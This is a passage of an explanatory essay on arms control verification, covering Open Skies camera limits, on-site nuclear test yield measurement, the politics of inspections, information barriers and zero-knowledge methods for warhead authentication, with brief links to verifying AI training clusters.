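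Resolution also measures only one kind of detail. An infrared image at 50 cm is blurrier than a photograph at 30 cm, but it can show how much fuel is in a storage tank or whether an engine has been running. UNIDIR adds that analysts can use a sharp black-and-white photograph to sharpen a blurred infrared or colour picture of the same place. Limiting each sensor separately therefore does not limit what someone can learn from all of them together.

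### How the observed state could check the limits

Open Skies gave the observed state several ways to confirm that the cameras were no better than agreed. Before a flight, its experts could examine the aircraft and demand a demonstration flight of up to two hours. Covers that crews could open only from outside the aircraft stopped the sensors from working on the way in and out of the country. The observed state could put its own monitors on board, or insist that the visitors use an aircraft it supplied. Film stayed on board during the flight and went into sealed containers afterwards. The treaty also prohibited sending images by radio from the aircraft, since such transmissions might have helped someone aim an attack.

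The treaty's exact limits on sensors unexpectedly made it easier for members to share the data. NATO had first proposed to allow any imaging sensor but keep the data within each alliance, because the Warsaw Pact could have studied the pictures to learn how to hide things better. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, that argument lost its force once the treaty set exact limits, since every country could then calculate what the cameras would show. The members agreed that any of them could buy copies of the data from any flight.

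The limits were still not fully enforceable. A camera resolves finer detail when the aircraft flies lower, so the 30 cm limit held only if the crew stayed at or above a minimum height. The committee warned that monitoring the height and angle of each sensor in flight would not be easy. If a crew took forbidden pictures, the host could protest and object to their processing, but it had no certain way, short of force, to stop the visitors from leaving with them.

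Advance notice also limited how precisely the flights could show what the host was doing at a given time. The Congressional Research Service (2016) explains that the observing state had to announce its arrival 72 hours ahead, which gave the host time to suspend sensitive activities, but that the host could not close any part of its territory. The observing state then presented its route at least 24 hours before take-off. UNIDIR considers this enough time to hide movable equipment, but it is too little to hide an airfield or a tank factory.

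Coarse images are most useful to states that have no better ones. The committee expected the United States to gain little information from Open Skies at first because its satellites already saw more. In the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020), former Secretary of State George Shultz describes the flights as the only source of timely overhead images for most members.

It is hard to say how much the limits themselves helped bring the Soviet Union in. Moscow had also resisted opening all of its territory, but it agreed to do so in November 1991, a few months after a failed coup that UNIDIR credits with breaking the deadlock. It accepted the sharper radar that same autumn. The precision it would tolerate changed with its politics within about 18 months, even though what a radar image could reveal had not changed.

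### Digital cameras and the end of American and Russian participation

Russia objected during the talks to a general category of electro-optical sensors, which record images electronically, so the treaty listed only video cameras. In 2016, Russia itself asked to fit digital electro-optical sensors to one of its aircraft. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that some critics expected the sensors to give Russia more precise intelligence. The Center considers the modernisation largely a move from film to digital images that adds no new capabilities.

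Both views could be right, because the resolution limit stayed the same while the use of the pictures changed. UNIDIR had described how software could compare digital images from two flights and mark where something had changed, which takes human analysts a long time. A resolution limit in centimetres does not restrict what better software can extract from the same image. The treaty did require consensus among members before anyone introduced new types of sensor.

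The United States left the treaty in November 2020, citing Russian violations, and Russia left in December 2021. The other members continue without the two countries whose mutual suspicion had prompted the treaty. Before the American exit, two Hamburg researchers quoted in The Moscow Times (2020) warned that European allies would lose important intelligence, since most of them had no reconnaissance satellites.

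Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, argue that the United States also lost out, because information from the flights had been critical to it in dealing with Russian activities in Ukraine in 2014. Because treaty images are coarse, governments can show them to allies and adversaries without revealing their own intelligence sources, which they can't do with the best satellite pictures. This advantage did not keep the United States or Russia in the treaty.

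### Measuring an explosion without recording the weapon

In 1974 the two superpowers signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited each underground nuclear test to 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT, but they did not ratify it for 16 years. The Reagan administration argued that yield estimates from distant seismometers could be wrong by a factor of two and wanted to measure yields at the test site, while many seismologists thought their instruments were accurate enough. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site. Egel and Vaynman cite joint experiments of this kind as a reason both governments changed their minds about what the measuring tools could do.

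A new protocol, signed in June 1990, allowed the other side to take on-site measurements of any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The method works as follows:

1. Technicians lower a long electrical cable into a hole beside the nuclear device.
2. A recorder sends pulses down the cable and times their echoes from the far end.
3. When the device explodes, a shock wave spreads through the rock and crushes the cable, so that the intact part becomes shorter and the echoes return sooner.
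4. The echo times give the position of the shock from moment to moment. In a given type of rock a larger explosion drives a faster shock, so analysts can calculate the yield.

American officials put the error at about 30%. A reading of 150 kilotons would then mean a true yield of very roughly 115 to 195 kilotons. A measurement that precise can expose a large violation but not a small one.

A cable this close to a bomb can also pick up signals from the radiation and electromagnetic pulse that the bomb gives off in the first millionths of a second. The timing of those signals could help an expert work out secret details of how the weapon functions. The protocol therefore provided for anti-intrusiveness devices, which blocked the early signals and passed the later ones from the crushed cable. The verifier also brought two identical sets of equipment. The testing state chose which set the verifier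 would use and could examine the other, so a verifier who tampered with the equipment risked discovery.

This arrangement reduced the leakage of design information without degrading the yield measurement, because the two kinds of information reached the cable at different times. The verifier still learned the approximate yield, which was more than it needed to tell whether the test had exceeded 150 kilotons. Both states evidently found revealing the yield easier to accept than exposing a design.

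The method was rarely used. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990, two months before the protocol took effect, and the United States stopped testing in 1992. The protocol is evidence that two nuclear rivals could agree on a filter inside a measuring instrument, but the few cases came while relations were improving, so they are weak evidence of how the method would have worked if the two sides had been more suspicious of each other.

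### Agreements without inspectors

Coe and Vaynman tested their model of the transparency–security trade-off against three periods of history. In a 1951 report, the CIA had already observed that more thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but expose more American secrets. It recommended limiting inspections even though nothing else could assure Soviet compliance.

Officials between the world wars wrote unusually frankly about what inspections might reveal. In 1932 the British Admiralty argued that nobody needed inspectors to establish how many warships a country had or how large their guns were. But inspectors could also expose stocks of war material, some of which had fallen to a level that Britain could tolerate only while other countries did not know about it. Ministers feared that if inspectors revealed the shortage, France would stop believing Britain's promise to help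 defend it against Germany. American officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

Inspection would have worked, since even the French, who were inclined to be strict, admitted that Allied supervision of German disarmament after the First World War had been effective. But Germany had lost the war and could not refuse. Among themselves, the great powers limited only large warships, which took years to build and which spies and newspapers could count. They left out armies and air forces because they would have had to go inside a factory to tell whether it made civil aircraft or would build bombers in wartime.

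The British case is good evidence that a state with no plan to cheat may still refuse inspection to protect its secrets, since Britain wanted to hide weakness. It is weaker evidence that coarser checks win cooperation, because nobody in Coe and Vaynman's account offered Britain an inspection of aircraft factories that would have left its stocks of war material unseen.

A similar solution worked for long-range missiles. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on them with extensive inspections, but the Soviet Union rejected the proposal. The SALT I agreements of 1972 limited missile launchers without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites. The missiles had also become easier to recognise. In the early 1960s Soviet military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, but by the end of the decade many missiles stood in hardened silos,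 which look nothing like space launch sites.

### Iraq and the two rounds of INF talks

Iraq had to accept inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War but obstructed them at particular places. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, find that nearly all the obstructed visits involved Saddam Hussein's palaces or the Special Security Office. The palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office was in charge of both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him.

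Saddam had reason to worry about inspections. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American leaders took Iraq's obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, though Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996.

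Iraq is the closest of these cases to a controlled comparison, because the same government treated the same inspectors differently depending on what a site would expose. The pattern alone would also fit a government hiding weapons, since the office handled both secrets. Only the tapes and the searches after the 2003 invasion distinguish the two explanations, and verifiers have neither when they need to decide. It is also unclear whether a coarser check would have helped, because Washington wanted proof that no weapons work was going on anywhere, and Iraq meant to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

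The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) treaty of 1987 is the clearest case of negotiators reaching agreement after reducing what inspectors could see. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many were small enough to move by truck at night, so satellites could not track them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time in almost any missile facility. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors study stealth technology, radar and industrial processes.

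In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for continuous access to only one production plant. A sensor at the plant would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles made there. Both sides knew the Soviet Union could hide some violations under this plan.

But the Soviet view of secrecy also changed between the two rounds. Coe and Vaynman report that the political leadership came to see the military's objections as a cover for waste and incompetence, which might be embarrassing if inspectors found them but would not give the other side a military advantage. Egel and Vaynman add that earlier Soviet leaders had feared openness partly because it might lead their own citizens to doubt the system. We therefore can't tell from the treaty how much of the agreement was due to the narrower inspections and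 how much to a Soviet government that wanted to hide less.

### Why coarse checks suit some technologies

Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley applies to AI, explain this variation by two features of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and so how many unrelated secrets an inspector is likely to come across. The two features produce four situations:

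| | Few other secrets nearby | Many other secrets nearby |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Missiles in silos: satellites were enough | Warships and combat aircraft: spies, or inspections at agreed places |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear fuel plants: states accepted intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons and drones: no agreement |

A coarse check can detect a violation that is large and looks unlike anything the rule permits, such as a battleship, but not one that differs from permitted activity only in a detail. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations looks the same from outside as one that enriches it for bombs, so inspectors have to go in and measure. States have accepted these inspections partly because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal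 nuclear technology, but not that they would learn about the army.

Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989 because the weapons were hard to tell apart from other spacecraft and inspections risked exposing secrets. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviet Union repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. Closer inspection could in principle have shown whether a spacecraft was a weapon, but American officials thought it would reveal too much about their other satellites.

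Daley places large AI training clusters between missile silos and biotechnology, where a single fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A coarse check may show that the buildings exist, but it is much harder to tell what runs inside them. By this reasoning, coarse checks should work better for a rule about how many chips a country operates than for one about what the chips compute.

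### Who decides what is adequate

In her history of nuclear verification, Nancy Gallagher gives a different reason why agreements fail. In Daley's summary, she argues that instruments limit what a verifier can detect, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. During the test-ban debates, experts knew that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy and called any chance of evasion disqualifying. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep it secret. Both sides used real science, but it did not settle how much certainty a treaty needed.

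If Gallagher is right, a less precise check has a political drawback that the formal models omit. It leaves more uncertainty for opponents to point to, and they may ask for a more precise check because they expect the other side to refuse. UNIDIR thinks it plausible that Eisenhower made his 1955 proposal knowing that Moscow would reject it.

Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is so difficult only because inspections usually expose so much. If inspections exposed little, each side could accept enough of them to satisfy the other side's hawks. This may well be true of opponents who sincerely fear cheating, but it cannot be true of those who oppose any limit and use verification as an excuse, since they would demand stricter verification again.

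The INF talks support part of each argument. American negotiators lowered their demands after they considered what Soviet inspectors would see in American factories, which fits Coe and Vaynman's emphasis on secrets. But mobile missiles had not become any easier to find, so the standard for adequate detection had changed for reasons other than the difficulty of catching a cheat. The gap between three inspections and seven looks similar, because fear of espionage explains why Khrushchev wanted few visits but not why seven would have been adequate and three would not.

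### Would the other side have refused a finer check?

The treaty record almost never shows how a government would have responded if offered a finer check at the same moment, so it rarely establishes whether lower precision won cooperation. Negotiators change several terms at once, and a government that accepts a coarse check has no reason to reveal that it would have accepted more. By March 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, was calling for inspections in Europe with no right of refusal. His call came after the INF treaty and concerned a different negotiation, but it suggests that the verifier may sometimes have given up precision it could have had.

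Refusals are also hard to interpret. Internal papers show that British ministers feared exposure, but Soviet records on verification are much thinner. Coe and Vaynman also studied only a small number of cases, which they picked to cover different periods and weapons, so the share that fits their theory can't be used to estimate how often secrecy blocks agreements in general.

The most recent case is New START, signed in 2010, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The host could cover the warheads on a missile so that inspectors could count them without seeing their shape. Inspections ended for reasons that had little to do with precision. They stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, citing American support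 for Ukraine.

The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries with no treaty limit on their long-range nuclear forces. Each can still count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, but has no treaty right to look under a missile's nose cone and count the warheads.

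## Trials of nuclear instruments that report only an agreed result

Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues write in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance* that inspectors under New START used radiation detectors only to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, expect that future treaties may limit the total number of warheads. A verifier would then have to confirm that a closed container holds a warhead without learning how the warhead works.

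Radiation makes this possible but also risky. Each radioactive isotope (a variety of an element with a particular atomic weight) gives off gamma rays at its own fixed energies. A detector that measures these energies precisely produces a spectrum, a set of sharp peaks. The peaks of uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the essential ingredients of nuclear weapons, identify them almost beyond doubt.

The heights of the peaks carry more information. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, treat the count rate at each peak as a product, which in slightly condensed form is

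*C* = *S* × *M* × *G* × *F* × *D*.

*S* is the number of gamma rays of that energy that each gram of the isotope emits per second, and *M* is the mass of the isotope. *G* is the share of gamma rays that escape from the material, *F* the share that get through everything around it, and *D* the share that the detector catches. Physicists know *S* from tables and can measure *D* in a laboratory. *G* and *F* vary from peak to peak because matter stops low-energy gamma rays more easily. Comparing several peaks from one isotope therefore gives clues about the layers the gamma rays passed through.

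### The Black Sea measurements

On 5 July 1989 the Soviet navy let American scientists measure a real warhead on the cruiser Slava, near Yalta. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group, had arranged the visit with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The US government opposed the visit because it did not want Soviet inspectors on American ships in return.

The ship carried a single nuclear-armed cruise missile. The Americans put a germanium detector on its launch tube, about 70 cm from the centre of the warhead, and sorted the gamma rays into 4,096 energy channels. They counted 393 gamma rays per second there, compared with 36 on the empty tube next to it and 11 on the open deck.

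The spectrum clearly showed uranium-235 and plutonium-239. It also showed the effect of the layers in between. Plutonium-239 emits 137 times as many gamma rays at 414 keV (thousand electronvolts, a unit of energy) as at 769 keV, but the detector counted only ten times as many. Fetter and colleagues drew several conclusions that nobody needed in order to tell whether the missile was nuclear:

| Conclusion | Evidence in the spectrum |
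|---|---|
| The Soviet Union had made the uranium from recycled reactor fuel | Gamma rays from the decay of uranium-232, which forms in reactors |
| The plutonium was about 96% plutonium-239, slightly purer than typical American weapons plutonium | The strength of two americium peaks |
| Very little heavy metal surrounded the uranium | Gamma rays at 186 keV, which travel only about a third of a millimetre through uranium on average |

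They then tried to work out the design by fitting models of nested shells to the data. Plutonium masses from 3 to 6 kg all gave acceptable fits, because a change in one layer could offset a change in another. They concluded that such detectors could not reveal sensitive design details if inspectors measured at only a few places for less than an hour.

The Russian weapons laboratories disputed this, according to Cochran's *The Black Sea Experiment* (2011). Cochran, who led the American team, also heard that scientists at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory had started from a library of American designs and looked for the parameters that best fitted the spectrum. They reportedly concluded that the warhead had two stages. Cochran had suggested in *Black Sea Experiment Only a Start* (1989) that discovering this might take a series of readings several centimetres apart.

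The Livermore story is second-hand, and Cochran does not think the finding harmed Soviet security. If the story is true, the same spectrum revealed more to a weapons laboratory than to physicists who had to start from nothing. An inspected party therefore has to guess what the verifier already knows in order to judge how much a measurement will reveal.

The visit also showed that a limit on measuring time can be hard to enforce. Soviet officials allowed ten minutes, and a KGB officer stood over the team to enforce this. Cochran and Fetter inserted some setup and calibration periods before the official count and left with 24 minutes of data, which cut the random error by about a third. They could do this because the Soviet side did not control the recorder.

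Soviet scientists flew helicopters carrying neutron detectors past the same ship and detected the warhead from about 70 metres away. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo note in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* that these detectors could not tell what type of warhead it was. They revealed less about the design than the germanium detector did, but they worked without the ship's cooperation. At the institute that built them, Cochran later heard that the Soviet Union used them to spy on American ships and could count unshielded warheads on deck to within one.

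Fetter and colleagues suggested protecting designs by recording only narrow bands of energy, for example around 186, 414, 769 and 2,614 keV. That would have hidden most of the spectrum, but the band at 2,614 keV would still have exposed the recycled uranium, and comparing the two plutonium bands would have given a clue to the shielding. Cochran's version would leak less because it would record only whether chosen peaks were present, not their heights.

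### From the detector to the light

Restricting what human inspectors see had already proved difficult. Cliff and colleagues describe Field Test 34, an American exercise in 1967 in which inspectors with different levels of access tried to distinguish real weapons from fakes during dismantlement. Inspectors with little access guessed many of their answers, and they needed complete access to be reasonably certain. Yet over the whole exercise they picked up 56% of the classified information exposed to them, and their lack of training seems to have kept them from collecting more.

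An information barrier lets a machine have the access instead. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe a design that American, Russian and international experts had provisionally agreed for plutonium in sealed containers. It works as follows:

1. Operators check the background radiation and calibrate the detectors with known sources.
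2. They put the container in a shielded chamber, where a neutron counter and a germanium gamma-ray detector measure it, preferably at the same time. Their only controls are simple switches.
3. A computer calculates the mix of plutonium isotopes from the gamma rays and combines it with the neutron count to find the mass. The computer has no hard drive, nobody can rewrite its program, and it loses all measurement data when the power goes off.
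4. A separate stage compares each result with an agreed threshold.
5. A one-way connection passes only a yes or no for each question to the display, as a green or red light.
6. If anyone opens the equipment during a secret measurement, a "security watchdog" cuts the power and so erases the data.

The computer needs both detectors because the neutrons come mainly from plutonium-240, which makes up only a small part of the metal. If the neutron count indicates 132 g of plutonium-240 and the gamma rays show that this isotope is 6.6% of the total, the container holds 2 kg of plutonium. If the share is 17.2%, the container holds only 0.77 kg. The computer therefore has to work out the exact composition, which may be secret, even though it reports a much simpler result.

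Information could also escape through the power supply or as radio signals, so the design includes shielding and filters. *Information Barriers* (MacArthur) recommends several moderately strong layers of protection rather than a single very strong one, so that no single failure releases a secret. People in the room are also a risk. *Use of Information Barriers to Protect Classified Information* (MacArthur, Johnson and colleagues, 1998) warns against uncontrolled film badges, which staff wear to record their radiation dose, because a badge is a radiation detector.

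### Attributes and templates

The lights in this design report attributes, such as "contains more than 2 kg of plutonium". A template check instead tests whether an item's radiation matches a stored recording from an item the verifier trusts.

Template checks can work with coarse data. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) point out in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that a system from Sandia National Laboratories recognises items from 16 numbers, one for each broad band of gamma-ray energy. The Pantex weapons plant in Texas has used a predecessor since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium pits (the cores of nuclear weapons) in their containers. But Pantex checks American weapons for the United States, so this record does not show whether a rival would trust the result.

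An attribute check doesn't need a trusted warhead as a reference, but it can't tell a warhead from any other object with enough of the right plutonium. Göttsche and Kirchner (2017), in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*, examine the added difficulty of measuring correctly when inspectors don't fully know how the item is built. A template check can distinguish one type of warhead from another, but someone has to store a secret recording and show that it came from a genuine warhead. If the first item was a fake, the system will accept every identical fake and reject real warheads. Reference recordings of AI chips have the same problem.

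### What the Trilateral Initiative built and left unsettled

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on these instruments from 1996 to 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative, which aimed to place plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons under permanent international monitoring. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, recalls in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the group first looked for an instrument that could measure freely but physically could not extract secrets. The group found none, so it chose attribute checks behind an information barrier.

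The group also limited what it would verify. It considered confirming that items were warheads or warhead parts of a particular model, but judged that this would raise much greater security concerns and require trustworthy templates. Instead, it decided to accept secret forms of plutonium without trying to establish that they came from warheads. The machine would check that plutonium was present, that the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as is typical of weapons material, and that the mass exceeded a minimum set for each facility.

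As a working rule, the group treated the loss of about 1% of the monitored stock as strategically important. This threshold determined how many containers inspectors would have to check. If ten containers in a store of 1,000 were fakes, inspectors would need to measure about 258 at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

American engineers demonstrated a first prototype at Los Alamos in June 1999. In August 2000, outside the Initiative, they showed Russian visitors a second prototype, which measured six attributes. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, the visitors chose which sample the operators would measure again with the full data on display. Langner and colleagues report that both prototypes had intermittent faults only when the barrier was active. The engineers spent a lot of time tracking these down because the barrier hid diagnostic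 information from them as well as secrets from inspectors.

In 2002 the working group reported that it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from monitoring this material. But the two governments never signed the agreements needed to begin. Cliff and colleagues explain that the United States wanted to submit whole pits, while Russia wanted to melt its pits into 2 kg balls. Russia's representative could not get permission from Moscow to negotiate, and new governments in both countries lost interest. The parties also did not decide what would happen if an item failed the test. The Initiative shows that rivals can design an information barrier together, but it does not show that a barrier is enough to get them to participate.

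### The demonstration at Sarov

Work on the Russian version continued at the nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov. In June 2009 its staff demonstrated the finished system to American observers over three days. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues (2010), in *AVNG System Demonstration*, report that the lights were correct for every object:

| Object | Plutonium? | Plutonium-240 ratio below 0.1? | More than 2 kg? |
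|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg of plutonium, ratio 0.07 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3.5 kg of plutonium, ratio 0.07 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 kg of plutonium, ratio 0.25 | Yes | No | No |
| Imitation made of other radioactive materials | No | – | – |

The staff also tried to make the system fail. They opened a door during a secret measurement, cut the power, pressed the emergency stop and replaced the calibration source with an empty container. The system shut itself down or rejected the measurement, as it should have.

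These were fairly easy tests of accuracy. The laboratory had also made a source with 2 kg of plutonium and a ratio of 0.10, exactly at both thresholds, but Kondratov and colleagues list no measurement of it. If the mass reading had a typical error of 5%, an item containing 2.1 kg would fail about one time in six, while one containing 2.5 kg would almost never fail. The parties therefore have to set the threshold well below the plutonium mass they expect in each item, so someone could remove some plutonium unnoticed.

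Kondratov and colleagues also describe only one measurement of a plutonium source in the secure mode, in which the observers saw nothing but the lights. For this measurement, the staff filled in a groove on the container that marked its contents as unclassified. The container held the 1 kg source with the ratio of 0.25, so the observers did not see the secure mode pass an item on all three tests.

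### Why both sides find the machine hard to trust

The inspected party needs to be sure that the machine does not reveal secrets, and the verifier needs to be sure that its light shows the true result. Measures that reassure one party tend to worry the other. If the verifier can examine the inside of the machine during a measurement, it may see secrets, but if the machine stays closed, the inspected party could have rigged it to show a green light.

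MacArthur and colleagues observe that the inspected party mainly fears a red light on a genuine item, whereas the verifier mainly fears a green light on a fake. They recommend that the parties agree on both error rates, because a single accuracy figure does not distinguish between the two errors.

The Trilateral group considered two ways to supply the equipment. If the IAEA built it, the states might need 18 months to examine it for hidden transmitters. The group preferred that the states build several copies. The IAEA would take one to study while the others stayed under seal. If a state had rigged every copy, a thorough study of any one would expose the tampering. If it had rigged one copy in ten, a random choice would have a 10% chance of finding the rigged copy, though that copy would also do less damage.

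The verifier may not be able to inspect the equipment after it has produced the result the verifier is asked to believe. MacArthur and colleagues explain that a detector may become classified once it has been near a secret object, and remain so after the object has gone. They recommend designs in which as many parts as possible can return to unclassified status.

*AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) describes how the Sarov system addressed the verifier's need to trust the result. The system had two computers. One controlled the doors and lights and detected whether the container was classified. The other analysed the measurements and received no information from the first, so it could not use a signal from the first to give correct results for test samples and false ones for secret items. A hidden program could still respond to something in the item itself,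 such as a small extra source with a distinctive gamma ray.

The American observers at Sarov followed events by telephone from a conference room away from the machine and watched the video each afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they asked the operators to smile and wave at particular moments and gave them unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, to show on camera. They also chose which plutonium source to measure next. Thron and colleagues conclude that such methods build confidence in layers but generally do not provide certainty.

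Langner and colleagues also suggest testing the system with an electronic generator that imitates the pulses from a detector. An inspector could then run the system without relying on samples that the inspected party controls. This method tests the electronics and software but not the detector.

### How much a single light can reveal

Reinhardt and colleagues offer a mathematical test for an information barrier. Let *X* be the secret and *Y* the light. The barrier is perfect if

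*p*(*X*|*Y*) = *p*(*X*),

which means that the verifier's beliefs about the secret are the same after seeing the light as before. This can hold exactly only if the light is statistically unrelated to the secret. A light that reports on plutonium mass can't meet this standard if the mass is secret and the verifier doesn't already know the answer.

The leakage is the average change in the verifier's beliefs, which information theorists call mutual information:

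*I*(*X*;*Y*) = Σ *p*(*y*) Σ *p*(*x*|*y*) log₂[*p*(*x*|*y*)/*p*(*x*)].

The outer sum runs over the possible lights and the inner sum over the possible secrets. One bit is the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers.

Suppose a verifier thinks the mass of an item is equally likely to fall in any of four ranges: 1–2 kg, 2–3 kg, 3–4 kg or 4–5 kg. A green light for "more than 2 kg" rules out one range and reveals 0.42 bits. A red light shows that the mass is in the 1–2 kg range and reveals 2 bits. On average, the light reveals 0.81 bits. If the verifier already knew that the mass was above 2 kg, the green light would reveal nothing.

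The inspected party can't know what the verifier believes beforehand, so Reinhardt and colleagues propose judging a barrier by the most it could leak under any prior beliefs. They tried this in a simulation where a genuine item contained caesium-137 and either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88, and the owner wanted to hide which. The machine counted gamma rays in one energy band and showed "valid" if the count fell within an accepted range. At one setting, this result alone leaked nearly 0.8 bits of the 1-bit secret.

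The leak arises because a verifier may have other information. For example, it may have already narrowed the contents down to a genuine item with cobalt or a fake with yttrium. If the machine reliably identifies fakes, its result then also shows which metal the item contains. A more accurate machine reveals more in this situation.

Narrowing the accepted range to less than one standard deviation on either side made the leak very small. But the count rates in the simulation imply that a machine with this setting would reject a genuine item at least 45% of the time. Reinhardt and colleagues call this a potentially reasonable design in their example, though they warn that the result does not generalise. In a real treaty, the parties probably could not tolerate so many false alarms unless they could repeat the measurement, and each repetition would leak a little more information.

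### Comparing objects without recording them

Physical zero-knowledge methods, unlike information barriers, arrange the measurement so that the instrument never holds the secret in readable form. Alexander Glaser, the computer scientist Boaz Barak and the physicist Robert Goldston proposed such a method in 2014.

In their method, a beam of neutrons passes through an object and makes marks in an array of detectors behind it. Suppose a genuine warhead would produce *T* marks in a particular detector. The inspected party secretly loads that detector with *N* − *T* marks beforehand, where *N* is a number that both sides know. If the object under test produces *X* marks, the final count is

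*N* − *T* + *X*,

which equals *N* if the object matches. Every detector then shows the same number apart from random variation, and the verifier sees a featureless image.

The inspected party could try to cheat by preparing detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, the verifier decides at random which set of detectors to use on the trusted warhead and which on the item under test. A set prepared for the fake will produce a visible mismatch if the verifier uses it on the real warhead. The probability that the cheating goes undetected is 1/2 after one round, but only 1/1,024 after ten.

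Random variation limits how small a difference the method can detect. With *N* = 10,000, a detector's count typically varies by 100, so a 1% difference at one spot would not stand out. Longer exposure makes the test more sensitive. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues reported an experimental demonstration in a 2014 paper, one of several Princeton papers on the method in NTI's *Information Protection & Information Barriers*. The group's tests on arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes show that the comparison works, but not how it would perform on a warhead.

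R. Scott Kemp and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a way to compare isotopes as well as shapes. Their method sends a beam of high-energy photons through the warhead and then into a foil containing the same isotopes in proportions that only the inspected party knows. Each isotope in the warhead removes photons of particular energies, which makes the same isotope in the foil glow less. The detectors measure only the foil's glow, so the verifier can't separate the warhead's effect from the foil's. It can still check whether two warheads give the same result with the same foil. Laboratory tests have used stand-ins for warheads containing depleted uranium.

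Sandia's CONFIDANTE system compares two objects directly, with no stored image at all. A detector sits inside a rotating mask with the objects on opposite sides. Wherever the mask blocks neutrons from one object, it lets neutrons through from the matching part of the other. If part *i* of the two objects emits *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* neutrons per second towards the detector, and *mᵢ*(*t*) is the share of the first that the mask lets through at time *t*, the count rate is

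Σ *aᵢmᵢ*(*t*) + Σ *bᵢ*[1 − *mᵢ*(*t*)] = Σ *bᵢ* + Σ (*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*)*mᵢ*(*t*).

For identical objects, the last term is zero and the rate stays constant. In *Sensitivity Studies for CONFIDANTE*, Krentz-Wee and Marleau note that both sides can therefore watch the data in real time, which a conventional information barrier does not allow for secret items.

The constant rate still reveals the objects' total neutron output, so the method protects their geometry but not every secret. If the objects differ, the count rate changes and reveals something about how. A small positioning error can also change the rate and reveal information, even with identical warheads, because the edges no longer cancel out. Krentz-Wee and Marleau studied such misalignments partly for this reason, and an inspected party would want to rehearse the setup before letting anyone watch.

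In *CONFIDANTE Demonstration Prototype Report*, Marleau and Krentz-Wee found that a prototype with a spherical mask could distinguish between different objects in the laboratory, and the results agreed well with their design studies. Sandia has also tried the method on plutonium dioxide hemispheres. In *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2024) describe a newer version that images in two dimensions and uses simple hardware to raise an alarm.

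None of these methods shows that the trusted object is a real warhead, because two identical fakes would also match. A verifier could ask for the trusted object to come from a deployed missile that the verifier picks at random, since a state is unlikely to rely on missiles with fake warheads. That would require access to the missile and continuous monitoring of the warhead from then on.

### Enrichment monitors

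Inspectors already use yes-or-no instruments at some uranium enrichment plants. Reactor fuel usually contains less than 5% uranium-235, and the IAEA classes uranium with 20% or more as highly enriched. The agency needs to know whether a fuel plant is secretly producing highly enriched uranium, while the operator wants to protect the design of its centrifuges and how they are connected.

At the Capenhurst plant in England, the IAEA has used a monitor that reports only whether the uranium gas in a pipe is low-enriched. The monitor sits on the pipe and measures the uranium-235 inside by counting gamma rays at 186 keV, the same uranium-235 peak that the Americans recorded on the Slava. A separate measurement gives the total amount of gas, and dividing the amount of uranium-235 by that total gives the enrichment.

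Checking the gas is easier than checking a warhead because the gas is not secret, so inspectors can calibrate the monitor with samples of known enrichment. But the monitor measures only the pipe it is installed on, and an alarm at 20% comes late because enriching natural uranium to that level takes about nine tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

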